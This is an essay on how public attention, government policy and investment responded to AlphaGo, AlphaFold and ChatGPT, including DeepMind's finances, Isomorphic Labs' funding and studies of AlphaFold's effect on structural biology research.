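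Google DeepMind says that over 200 million people watched the 2016 match, but this figure is hard to check. At the end of the match, Google reported that tens of millions of people had watched live streams in China, and that a hashtag about it had received 200 million page views on the Chinese social network Sina Weibo. One person can view a page many times, so page views don't measure how many people watched. The matching figures may be a coincidence, since television could have added many people to the streaming audience. But even tens of millions is a huge audience for a board game, so the exact total doesn't matter much.

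Interest spread beyond Asia. Google noted a jump in American searches for the rules of Go. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* lists coverage by BBC Radio 2 and Radio 4, Sky News, the Financial Times and the Daily Mail. The list shows that the British media noticed the match, but not how many people were interested in it.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviews several newspaper studies that found a steep rise in reporting on AI from around 2014 to 2016. In one, about 40 per cent of all mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 came in the final year. AlphaGo can't explain all of this, because the rise seems to have begun before the match and continued well after it. Another study, mostly of well-known American and British outlets, found that coverage fell after 2018. If that's right, interest in AI was already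 falling before AlphaFold 2's success in 2020.

### South Korea's "AlphaGo shock"

The reaction was strongest in South Korea. The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* cites a headline about the "Horrifying Evolution" of AI and a Go correspondent who said that the mood one night was gloomy and many people drank.

Two days after the last game, President Park Geun-hye announced plans to invest about $860 million in AI by 2020. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* quotes her calling the country "ironically lucky" because it had learned the importance of AI from the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. According to the World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?*, the science ministry set out its strategy in response to the surge of public attention.

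Officials had probably started work earlier, since two days is hardly enough to design a programme of that size. The match gave them a reason to announce it and perhaps to make it bigger. Even so, this is about as clear a case as one could expect of a single AI result changing what a government did.

The interest also lasted. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, told The New Zealand Herald that the government hadn't paid much attention to investing in AI before the match, but that it had since become "a popular government catchphrase". He thought Korea was still well behind other countries in AI, so the attention hadn't yet produced much.

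### Did AlphaGo prompt China's AI plan?

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many accounts call AlphaGo the "Sputnik moment" behind it, after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. The dates support part of this story:

- **2015:** Robin Li, head of the Chinese search company Baidu, proposed a "China Brain" plan of heavy state investment in AI.
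- **March 2016:** AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.
- **April and May 2016:** Chinese agencies issued a robotics plan and a three-year plan for AI.
- **July 2016:** the central authorities approved the drafting of a national AI plan.
- **Summer 2016:** the government announced 15 scientific "megaprojects" for 2030, and AI wasn't one of them.
- **Late 2016:** the Obama administration published its own reports on AI strategy.
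- **February 2017:** AI became the sixteenth megaproject.
- **May 2017:** AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top Chinese player.
- **July 2017:** the State Council published the plan.

The best evidence for AlphaGo's influence comes from two professors who advised on the plan and told the New York Times that the Go defeats had affected the government's thinking. Quartz, Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) and *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) all draw on that report, so they aren't independent evidence.

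There is some separate evidence, though. Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese AI policy, says searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu spiked after the Lee Sedol match (Boston Global Forum, *How China tried and failed to win the AI race*, 2019). The authorities approved the drafting only four months after the match.

But people in China were already working on AI policy. Elsa Kania, an expert on Chinese defence technology, writes in *China's AI Agenda Advances* (The Diplomat, 2018) that the first push may well have come from private companies. The final plan resembles Li's 2015 proposal, and it built on research led by Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Pan's *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016) argued for a new stage of AI. Ding says it is a common myth that China's AI planning began with the 2017 document.

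Ding says the American reports caused a similar spike in Baidu searches, and that some Chinese policymakers took them as a sign that the United States was far ahead in planning. Kania thinks the reports got more attention in China than in the United States. The second spike suggests that interest had dropped again after the match.

Some accounts of what prompted China's 2017 national AI plan cite the wrong match. The investor Kai-Fu Lee describes Ke Jie's defeat as China's Sputnik moment, but Ke lost ten months after drafting of the plan began and two months before it was published. Accounts also differ on how many people watched. Newsweek (2019) describes "most of China watching" Ke lose, while Axios reports that the government blocked live coverage.

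AlphaGo therefore probably sped up the plan and gave it more political weight, but China would very likely have had a national AI plan without it. Kania writes that the match catalysed the decision "in part".

The plan also shows that officials treated AlphaGo, a Go program, as news about AI as a whole. Quartz describes sections on voice recognition, polar robots, and software for reading court documents. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) notes that the Chinese military was interested too, partly because Go resembles military strategy. This broad reading of AlphaGo is almost the reverse of the present complaint that people ignore specialised systems because they think AI means chatbots.

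### AlphaFold's quieter reception

DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2's CASP14 result on 30 November 2020, exactly two years before ChatGPT came out. Two days later Britain approved the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine, which was a bigger biology story that week.

Scientists noticed AlphaFold immediately. The journal Science named AI-powered protein prediction its Breakthrough of the Year for 2021, and the Lasker Award and the Nobel Prize followed. These honors are good evidence that scientists and science journalists rated AlphaFold highly both before and after ChatGPT's release.

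Nobel Prizes are weak evidence of wider opinion, because a small committee chooses the laureates and most people hear about them for only a day or two. The prize did put AlphaFold in the general news in October 2024, when public interest in chatbots was at its height. Many readers may have first learned about AlphaFold then, four years after the result.

AlphaFold has no audience figure to compare with AlphaGo's. The number of researchers who use its database measures how useful they find it, but not how many members of the public have heard of it.

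### ChatGPT and the news

The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release and faster than any earlier consumer app. If DeepMind's figure is right, more people watched AlphaGo's match. But the match lasted a week, and most viewers had nothing more to do with the program afterward, while ChatGPT's users could go back to it every day.

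News coverage of AI rose tenfold after ChatGPT's release, from a level that was already high by historical standards. Ryazanov and colleagues studied 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published in the six months before and the six months after the release. The articles came from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites (eight American, five British and five Indian). After the release, they more often featured experts and political leaders and linked AI with danger.

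In the six months before ChatGPT's release, DeepMind expanded its AlphaFold database in July 2022 and Meta released its own protein structure predictions that November. Both were big events in the field, but neither made AI nearly as big a story as ChatGPT did.

Ryazanov and colleagues didn't count articles about particular kinds of AI, so their study doesn't show that ChatGPT pushed AlphaFold out of the news. If news sites published 100 articles about AI before ChatGPT's release and 1,000 afterwards, with five on proteins each time, the share about proteins would fall from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent even though the number of protein articles stayed the same. Someone who mostly hears about chatbots therefore can't tell whether coverage of AlphaFold has shrunk or coverage of other AI has grown.

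The sample also leaves out paywalled newspapers like the New York Times, which may cover science more thoroughly than the Daily Mail or BuzzFeed. Journalists in 2020 might also have called AlphaFold "machine learning" rather than "AI", but the research team searched for that term as well, and it made no real difference.

Search data show the same trend as the news. Ryazanov and colleagues write that interest in AI on Google rose by "several orders of magnitude" from the year before. That is probably an exaggeration, or at least more than Google Trends can show. It reports interest in whole numbers from 0 to 100, where 100 is the busiest moment on the chart, so it can't distinguish a hundredfold rise from a thousandfold one. It also can't show what people wanted to know when they searched for "AI".

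### What people recognise as AI

Surveys are a more direct test of whether the public equates AI with chatbots. In December 2022, in the weeks after ChatGPT's release, the Pew Research Center gave about 11,000 American adults a short multiple-choice quiz on where AI appears in everyday life. About 68 per cent recognised it in fitness trackers that analyse exercise and sleep, and about 65 per cent in a chatbot that answers customers' questions. Americans were therefore about as likely to recognise AI in a product that doesn't converse as in one that does.

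Around the same time, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 4,000 British adults on 17 uses of AI. Nearly nine in ten thought AI was beneficial for assessing cancer risk from scans, one of the most popular uses in the survey. These respondents probably did not equate AI with chatbots.

However, both surveys gave people a list, and it's easier to recognise a use of AI than to think of one. Someone who ticks "cancer scans" may still picture ChatGPT when they hear "AI". The surveys also date from the start of the chatbot boom, and neither tested whether people had heard of protein structure prediction. A better survey would ask people every year to name something important that AI has done, without giving them any options.

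The Intermittent Conjecture post argued that people had always expected an AI to talk. The history column in Communications of the ACM supports this, tracing the fascination with conversational machines back to at least 1950, when Alan Turing proposed an imitation game in which a judge exchanges messages with a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was shocked by how seriously people took Eliza, a very simple program that turned their own words into questions.

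### What forecasters expected

AlphaGo came much sooner than people in the field had forecast. According to Quartz, experts in 2014 thought a computer was still about a decade away from beating a top player. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, guessed "maybe ten years", though he said he didn't like making predictions. That forecast pointed to 2024, about eight years after AlphaGo's win.

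Forecasters had come to favour AlphaGo by the time it played Lee Sedol, after DeepMind published the program's victory over Fan Hui in January 2016. On the day before the first game, forecasters on the website Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65 per cent chance of winning the match, and those on Metaculus, a similar site, gave it 64 per cent. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later recalled that expert forecasters had put the chance at only 20 per cent. He may have been thinking of another forecast, or he may have remembered the result as more surprising than it was.

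There is no equally clear forecast to check for protein structures. When the 2020 result came out, the biologist Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society, said it had arrived decades before many people in the field would have predicted. But he was speaking in hindsight, and people who hadn't thought about a date can easily believe they would have predicted a late one.

Scores from earlier CASP rounds are a rough substitute. On the hardest proteins, the best median score had barely moved for years before the first AlphaFold raised it by about 19 points, to 58.9, in 2018. A forecaster relying on the long-run trend would have expected slow progress after that. Even one who expected another 19-point gain would have predicted about 78 for 2020, below AlphaFold 2's score of 87.

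In both fields, people who took the latest result seriously predicted progress much more accurately than those who looked only at the long record, who badly underrated what was coming.

### From game-playing agents to language models

AlphaGo seems to have raised researchers' expectations too far for one approach, reinforcement learning on games. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy said that after reinforcement learning began to work on Atari games around 2013, much of the field tried to reach general intelligence by building agents that could play more and more games. For a few years, he said, "everyone was doing reinforcement learning on games", including the young OpenAI. AlphaGo came in the middle of this period, so it strengthened an existing trend rather than starting one.

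Karpathy now calls the whole effort "a misstep". At the time, he doubted that games would lead to AGI and worked instead on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. That also failed, because pressing keys at random almost never earns a reward. Developers now build such agents on top of LLMs, whose training already covers what web pages are and what buttons do. As a participant looking back, Karpathy may make the mistake seem more obvious than it was.

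In the forum discussion *[Link] AlphaGo*, one commenter objected early on to the argument that AlphaGo was a step towards general AI because human Go players use the same general-purpose brain for everything. The commenter said this "proves too much", because people could have said the same about chess and draughts programs, which hadn't led to general AI.

The best-known dispute over what AlphaGo meant for general AI is between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. They had been arguing since 2008 about "foom", a scenario in which a single AI system improves so quickly that it outstrips the rest of the world within weeks or hours. Yudkowsky thought this likely because he believed a few deep insights into how to build a mind could be enough. Hanson expected AI to grow across the whole economy because he thought a capable mind needs vast accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts,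 which no single project could produce.

In October 2017, just after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the program favoured his side of that debate. He gave three reasons. AlphaGo Zero played better without the centuries of human Go knowledge. A single laboratory had pulled far ahead with a fairly simple design, without buying components from other companies. Go programs had also gone from never beating a professional to far above human level in about two years, without even improving their own code.

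Yudkowsky accepted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo isn't a general AI. But he argued that even in Go, progress should have looked different if it depended on slowly accumulated knowledge.

Hanson replied that computer science has always had simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, which his view had never ruled out. Foom would need one small system to outdo the world at a range of tasks about as broad as the economy, and a Go program is little evidence that this could happen. He thought progress towards human-level AI, averaged over all kinds of task, had been slow enough that reaching it might take centuries.

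Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree about how much a narrow result can show. If a program like AlphaGo Zero had, say, a 20 per cent chance of appearing by 2017 on Yudkowsky's view of AI and a 10 per cent chance on Hanson's, someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now favour Yudkowsky's by two to one. If the two chances were about the same, as Hanson's reply implies, the program shouldn't change that person's opinion. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against how fast it would improve, so the result wasn't very likely on his view either, although he thought it was even less likely on Hanson's.

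LLMs then complicated the debate. A 2023 review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, considers which of the two would have been more surprised by what happened. AlphaGo Zero learned without human knowledge, but GPT-4, a far more general system, learned from a large share of everything people have written. That fits Hanson's view that accumulated human knowledge matters. The huge amount of computing that LLMs need also fits Hanson's side better, since Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as capable as a person's could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer.

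The review also says that two later game-playing systems, DeepMind's for StarCraft II and OpenAI's for Dota 2, needed human data to get started. That is true of DeepMind's system, but OpenAI's learned through self-play, without human games. The evidence from games therefore supports Hanson less than the review suggests.

Hanson was wrong about other things. He admired Cyc, a project to type human knowledge into a database as millions of separate facts, and expected AI systems to use it long before they could learn from ordinary writing. LLMs learned from ordinary writing without Cyc. They also use one fairly simple design for a very wide range of tasks, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. The review rates Hanson's record as slightly better overall but leaves the question of human knowledge open, because it depends on whether LLMs or systems like AlphaGo Zero turn out to matter more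 for general intelligence.

For a few years, many researchers expected too much from game-playing agents and too little from models trained on text. After ChatGPT, they shifted their hopes to language models, and by 2023 many of them doubted reinforcement learning, shortly before it became central to LLMs. Researchers seem to have given too much weight to whichever method had succeeded most recently.

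### Who paid attention, and for how long

AlphaGo drew enormous attention in East Asia and considerable attention elsewhere. In South Korea, that attention was still shaping government policy long after the match. In most other places it seems to have faded within months, as interest in sporting events usually does.

AlphaFold is more likely than AlphaGo to have received too little attention, but only from the general public. Scientists noticed it immediately and have used it ever since. The public probably paid it little attention even in the two years before ChatGPT, so there was little interest for chatbots to displace. Chatbots may have kept that interest from growing, but coverage of AlphaFold could also have stayed the same while coverage of everything else in AI multiplied.

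## Where the money went

Funding is better documented than attention, because companies have to file accounts and investors like to announce their deals. The record begins well before AlphaGo, with a few people who invested in DeepMind before it had any results.

### DeepMind's early investors and its sale

Peter Thiel, a Silicon Valley investor, put $2.3 million into DeepMind in its early days and got nearly half of the company, according to an essay published by 虎嗅网 that draws on a biography of Hassabis. Elon Musk later added $5 million. In 2013 the company raised another $25 million, more than half of it from the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, ended up with about 1 per cent, judging by a comment on the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.

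These were small sums even then. In 2012 the neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students auctioned a company made up of little more than the three of them. DeepMind bid $10 million, and Google won with $44 million.

Google never published the price it paid for DeepMind in January 2014. Rediff's *Google to buy artificial intelligence company DeepMind* (2014) repeated a figure of $400 million from the website Re/code, and Kopytoff gave a range of $400 million to $500 million. Later figures are higher: about $600 million in Pulse.ng's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, $650 million in the 虎嗅网 essay, and £400 million (about $660 million at the time) in Bloomberg's *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (2020). These later figures roughly agree, and the price was probably closer to $650 million than to $400 million.

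DeepMind's first investors did very well before AlphaGo had beaten a professional. At the time of the sale, Thiel's investment company held 4,490,487 of DeepMind's 16,406,358 shares, or 27 per cent. If it received 27 per cent of the $650 million price, it got about $178 million. That would be 77 times Thiel's $2.3 million investment, or less if the company had bought more shares later.

Hassabis sold DeepMind partly because he was tired of raising money and having to prove the company's worth each time, according to the 虎嗅网 essay. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) points out that the sale gave him a cash-rich parent company, which OpenAI and Anthropic still lack.

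### Years of losses, then profits from one customer

DeepMind is a British company, so it has to publish accounts. Turnover in the table below is what it received for its work.

| Year | Turnover (£ million) | Profit or loss (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 54.4 | −302.2 |
| 2018 | 102.8 | −470.2 |
| 2019 | 265.5 | −476.6 |
| 2020 | 826.2 | +43.8 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | +102 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | +61 |
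| 2023 | 1,527 | +113 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | +174 |

The figures for 2017 and 2018 come from BNN Bloomberg, those for 2019 from Bloomberg, and those for 2020 from ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*. The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), and those for the last two years from its report for 2024.

DeepMind lost about £1.25 billion in the first three of these years, and by 2018 it was losing nearly half a billion pounds a year. Most of its spending went on staff, who cost £398 million in 2018 alone. Google then waived a loan of £1.1 billion to help cover the losses. During the same three years, DeepMind built the first AlphaFold and began the second, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the work of 2019 had laid the foundations for the protein results. This spending was the pre-ChatGPT funding that Dubach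 pointed to, but it also paid for work on games, wind power and much else.

DeepMind's profits since 2020 come from sales to other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, so they are weak evidence of commercial success. The accounts describe all of DeepMind's turnover from 2021 to 2024, about £5.3 billion, as payment from the rest of the group for research and development. ITPro reported suspicions of "creative accounting" when DeepMind posted its first profit.

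The later figures look as though Alphabet pays DeepMind's costs plus a margin. Turnover was 7 per cent higher than administration expenses in 2022, 10 per cent in 2023 and 19 per cent in 2024. This is a normal arrangement between a large company and its subsidiary, but it means that DeepMind's turnover mostly measures how much Alphabet chose to spend on research and is a poor guide to what the research earned.

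The directors' reports also give no breakdown by project, so they don't show how much went to AlphaFold and how much to Gemini. DeepMind received slightly more in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, than in 2024. The chatbot boom may still have brought it extra resources, because other Alphabet companies formally employ its staff and probably pay for much of the computing that Gemini needs.

### What Google saved

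Google did get practical benefits from DeepMind. Bloomberg mentions a program that improved travel times on Google Maps and a system that saves energy in data centres. DeepMind reported in 2016 that the data-centre system had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 per cent. Its engineers trained neural networks on sensor readings, such as temperatures and pump speeds, to predict how efficiently a data centre would run under different settings. The system then recommended the settings it predicted would be most efficient.

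Suppose a company spends $500 million a year on electricity for its data centres, and a tenth of that goes on cooling. Using 40 per cent less electricity for cooling would save $20 million a year, about 3 per cent of DeepMind's 2019 loss. Google has built many more data centres since then, so its actual saving could be much larger, but savings on cooling alone probably didn't cover DeepMind's costs.

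AlphaGo often gets too much credit for the cooling system. Both use a neural network to judge options before choosing one, but the cooling system learned from records of real buildings, without self-play. The improvements Dean lists, such as better compression for YouTube, are more closely related to AlphaGo. They are also savings within Google, so they have no sale price to show what they were worth.

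Alphabet's share price is also a poor measure of investors' opinion of AlphaFold, because search and data centres can move it so much. IBTimes UK's *Google Parent Alphabet Bleeds $482B in Single Day* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company had its largest ever one-day fall in market value. It had just published results showing strong demand for AI cloud services, disappointing growth in search advertising and rising infrastructure costs.

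### Isomorphic Labs

Investment in Isomorphic Labs is the closest thing to a market price for AlphaFold's approach. Hassabis founded the company within Alphabet in 2021 to design drugs with AI, and it began taking outside investment in 2025. It raised $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November 2026. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) puts the total at $7.7 billion.

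Two American investment firms, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, led the November round, according to Isomorphic Labs (2026). Andreessen Horowitz, another big American investor, joined for the first time. The existing investors all contributed again: Alphabet, its funds GV and CapitalG, Thrive Capital, MGX of Abu Dhabi, Singapore's Temasek, and the UK Sovereign AI Fund. Some of the $5 billion therefore came from Alphabet, which owns Isomorphic, but Isomorphic didn't disclose how much in the announcement.

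Isomorphic hasn't disclosed its investors' valuation of the company. Koopman (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind’s London AI drug spinout eyes $50bn valuation* that it was seeking a valuation of up to $50 billion. At that price, $5 billion would buy roughly a tenth of a company that has not yet started a clinical trial. These investors' expectations for specialised AI in biology aren't low.

Drug companies have committed less money up front. Isomorphic has partnerships with Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson, according to *Isomorphic Labs Raised $5 Billion in a Series C* (2026). It announced the first two in January 2024. Lilly agreed to pay $45 million at the start and up to $1.7 billion later, and Novartis $37.5 million at the start and up to $1.2 billion later. The later payments depend on the research succeeding, so only about 3 per cent of the possible $3 billion was certain.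 Such deals are common in the drug industry, so the small first payments don't show that Lilly and Novartis have particular doubts about AI.

The money is also very concentrated. Drug-discovery start-ups raised a record $23.2 billion in 2026, according to Quartz figures cited in the same article. Isomorphic's two rounds that year would make up 31 per cent of that total if it includes both. A small team with a good idea about RNA structure may find it as hard to raise money as ever.

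### Other routes to general AI

Investors have also begun to fund people who think LLMs are the wrong route to general intelligence. David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, which relies on reinforcement learning, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, when it was about five months old. Kahn calls this the largest seed round ever in Europe; a seed round is usually a start-up's first and smallest. The company still had no product in June, when Stanciuc (2026) described its deal for computing power in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

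Yann LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to develop world models. In September, a newer world-model company, Emulate, was seeking up to $700 million, a month after three former DeepMind researchers founded it. The Financial Times reported a pre-money valuation of $3.7 billion, while Bloomberg reported $3 billion (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*). Emulate and its prospective investors hadn't yet agreed on terms.

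It would be hard to argue now that investors have no interest in these ideas, as someone could have in 2023. But they seem to favor famous people. Silver and LeCun were already well known, and one of Emulate's founders was a principal researcher on Genie 3, DeepMind's best-known world model. These rounds show how much investors will put into a well-known researcher with an unusual plan, but an unknown researcher with the same plan might get nothing.

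### Set against language models

All of this is small compared with the sums involved in LLMs. The figures for Anthropic below come from a securities filing, as reported in the November 2026 Fortune article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

| Company | Amount | What kind of money it is |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | Investment, March 2026 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | Investment, April 2026 |
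| Isomorphic Labs | $7.7 billion | Investment, three rounds since March 2025 |
| Anthropic | $17 billion | Revenue from July to September 2026 |
| Anthropic | About $895 billion | Future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure |

Anthropic's commitments are about 91 times the combined funding of the other three companies. However, this ratio compares money that Anthropic expects to spend, much of which will have to come from its customers, with money that investors have already agreed to provide.

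Revenue explains more of investors' behavior. Anthropic took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion in the same quarter a year later, though it made an operating loss of $567 million in the later quarter. Ineffable had nothing to sell, and Isomorphic had no drug on the market. An investor can like Silver's ideas and still prefer a company with Anthropic's revenue.

Comparing whole fields would be better than comparing a few famous companies, but the available figures don't divide neatly by field. Stanford University's AI Index is probably the best-known attempt, and its 2025 edition reported that generative AI received $33.9 billion in 2024, a little more than a fifth of all private investment in AI. That is a far smaller share than one would expect if investors thought AI meant chatbots.

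The one-fifth figure is misleading in both directions as a measure of the money tied to LLMs. It covers all generative AI, including programs that make pictures and videos. But the other four-fifths includes companies that sell data and computing to LLM developers, so a good part of that money depends on LLMs too. The figure is also out of date, because the largest LLM companies have raised far more in single rounds since 2024.

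PitchBook and Crunchbase, which sell data on start-ups, have a similar problem because they can give one company several labels. A start-up that designs proteins and uses an LLM to read scientific papers could count as biotechnology, AI, or both. Even Isomorphic is less clear-cut than it looks, because its announcement mentions "proprietary agents" that reason about biology, and developers usually build such agents on LLMs.

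### Why a large gap needn't be a mistake

Suppose that two projects cost $100 million each:

| | Free protein database | Paid chatbot feature |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to everyone together | $1 billion | $300 million |
| Income for the investor | $20 million | $150 million |
| Investor's gain or loss | −$80 million | +$50 million |
| Gain for society as a whole | +$900 million | +$200 million |

An investor who chooses to fund the chatbot feature hasn't made a mistake, but a government or charity that could have funded the database may have made one by not doing so.

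AlphaFold 2 resembles the database in this example, and few private investors would have financed it.

New technology usually benefits society more than it benefits the people who develop and fund it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations since the late 1940s. LLM companies also give a lot away, since most people who use ChatGPT don't pay for it. This gap would give private investors a socially bad reason to favour LLMs only if LLM developers kept a larger share of the benefits than developers of specialised systems do. They very likely keep a larger share than the developers of the free AlphaFold database, but it's much less obvious that they keep a larger share than a drug company with patents.

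The two kinds of system also have very different running costs. DeepMind calculated the structures in its database once, and another biologist can look one up at almost no extra cost. An LLM has to do new calculations for every question, so a company with more users needs more chips. Much of the spending on LLMs goes to serving customers. If AlphaFold had needed a data centre for every thousand biologists, more money would have been spent on it with no added benefit to science.

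Giving AlphaFold away did bring Alphabet some private return. The Nobel Prize must have helped Isomorphic raise money, and news reports on its funding nearly always mention it. But Isomorphic keeps its own drug-design system private, and DeepMind lets academics run AlphaFold 3 but bars commercial use. Investors have put much more money into this kind of AI as its owners have kept more of it private. That should be a bit worrying for people who want more funding for specialised systems because they benefit science, since the funding could grow while free results become scarce.

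Public money doesn't automatically fix this. The UK Sovereign AI Fund bought shares in Isomorphic, which entitles it to part of any profit but doesn't make the company's predictions free. A government that wants the social return could instead pay for open data, as Britain does with OpenBind, or pay to make finished models free to use. DeepMind's own academic donations and sponsorships fell from £14.4 million in 2023 to £3.9 million in 2024, which was about 0.3 per cent of that year's turnover.

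### What would show that investors got it wrong

If investors have put too little money into specialised systems, the few who did invest should earn unusually high returns. Suppose $100 invested in a typical specialised AI company in 2020 became $400 by 2030, while $100 in a typical LLM company became $200, and the risks were similar. Investors in 2020 would then have undervalued the specialised companies, even if they cared only about profit.

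A fair comparison would sort companies by their field at the time of investment, because successful companies often change what they do. It would also include failures. Thiel's stake in DeepMind may have returned 77 times his money, but few people would be discussing it if DeepMind had gone bankrupt in 2013.

The stock market record of a few older companies is evidence against the idea that investors underrate AI outside LLMs. Recursion and Exscientia, which both used specialised AI to look for drugs, went public in 2021 at $18 and $22 a share. When Recursion took over Exscientia in November 2024, it paid with its own shares, valuing each Exscientia share at only about $5. Biotechnology shares in general had also fallen since 2021, but by much less. Judging by the price three years later, investors in these two companies had paid too much. Two companies can't settle the matter, and neither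 had AlphaFold, but they show that investors can be too keen on AI outside LLMs, which complaints about neglect tend to leave out.

Isomorphic, Ineffable and AMI Labs, the companies that matter most now, all raised their first outside money in 2025 or 2026, so there are no data yet on what their investors will eventually earn. A higher valuation in the next round would only be another investor's guess. A new drug usually takes about ten years to develop, so the returns on Isomorphic may not be clear until well into the 2030s. The returns on LLM companies are uncertain too, since nobody knows whether their revenue will cover what they have promised to spend.

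None of these returns would show whether society has spent too little. To find that out, someone would have to estimate what AlphaFold has been worth to biologists and patients, most of whom never paid for it, and do the same for LLMs.

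## What AlphaFold has changed in biology and medicine

AlphaFold's database is free, so economists can't use sales to measure its value. Instead, they have measured what researchers did differently once they had it. They have found clear effects on basic research, though smaller than the best-known estimates, and so far almost none in medicine.

### The database and its users

DeepMind released about 365,000 predicted protein structures in July 2021, including those of nearly all human proteins. It released another 560,000 that December and more than 200 million in July 2022. More than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used the database, according to Isomorphic Labs. Jumper told Fortune (2025) that learning to use AlphaFold is "just a part of training to be a molecular biologist".

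The size of the database is a poor guide to its value, because biologists study few of the proteins in it. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that only 14 per cent of about 547,000 well-documented proteins had any research paper linked to them between 2017 and 2024, excluding papers that reported structures. Most of the 200 million predictions have probably not affected anyone's work yet.

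Citation figures can also overstate how many researchers have used AlphaFold. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that over 35,000 papers cite AlphaFold and that over 200,000 "incorporated elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methodology". The second figure closely matches an estimate by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation, which included papers linked to AlphaFold only through other papers. About 41,000 papers cited AlphaFold directly, and 68 per cent of those, or about 28,000, used it as a method. The papers that didn't cite it directly make up the rest of the 200,000, and many of their authors may never have used AlphaFold.

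### Do biologists now solve more structures?

The study DeepMind cites most prominently is the Innovation Growth Lab's *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025). It compared researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 with other structural biologists, and with researchers who had adopted other recent advances in the field. The AlphaFold group submitted experimental structures to the Protein Data Bank at a 45 to 49 per cent higher rate than ordinary structural biologists, but published only about 2.5 per cent more papers. The difference in submissions was smaller for the other advances.

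DeepMind supported this study, though the Innovation Growth Lab says it kept full control of the methods and the report. Selection bias is a bigger concern than the funding, because a laboratory that has just hired good researchers may both adopt AlphaFold and solve more structures. Hill and Stein cite research showing that the most productive structural biologists were the most likely to adopt it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers with similar earlier records, but they acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect.

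DeepMind's summary also leaves out some less flattering results. It mentions that research linked to AlphaFold is twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. This is true of individual papers, but the researchers and laboratories that used AlphaFold had no significant increase in clinical citations.

Hill and Stein counted all the experimental structures that biologists deposited, whether or not they used AlphaFold, and found almost no change in the rate after July 2021. This result and the earlier one could both be right. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) found that 20.5 per cent of the structures deposited in 2024 came with papers that cite AlphaFold 2. Suppose AlphaFold had made those groups 45 per cent more productive. For every 100 structures the field deposited, they would have solved about 14 without AlphaFold instead of 20.5,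 and the field's total would have been about 94. AlphaFold would then have raised the total by about 7 per cent, which is easy to miss in a noisy series.

More direct evidence shows that AlphaFold changed how biologists solve structures. X-ray data don't contain everything needed to work out a structure, so crystallographers usually start from the already solved structure of a similar protein. When none existed, they had to use slower methods. Now they can start from a prediction, and the Protein Data Bank often records which starting model they used. By early 2024, among X-ray structures that used a starting model and had no similar solved protein, over half started from an AlphaFold prediction.

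AlphaFold has mostly helped with experiments rather than replaced them. One reason is that its predictions still contain errors. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 proteins in which roughly 10 per cent of the residues that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of position. Another reason is that an experiment can capture a protein in a particular situation, such as with a drug attached.

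### Which proteins do they study?

Hill and Stein's most convincing result is about research that uses protein structures rather than research that produces them. Before AlphaFold, only about 8 per cent of the proteins in their database had an experimental structure. A prediction added little for those proteins but a lot for the rest, so Hill and Stein compared how research on the two groups changed. Papers on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to papers on the solved ones, and this relative increase reached 35 to 40 per cent by 2024, the end of the period.

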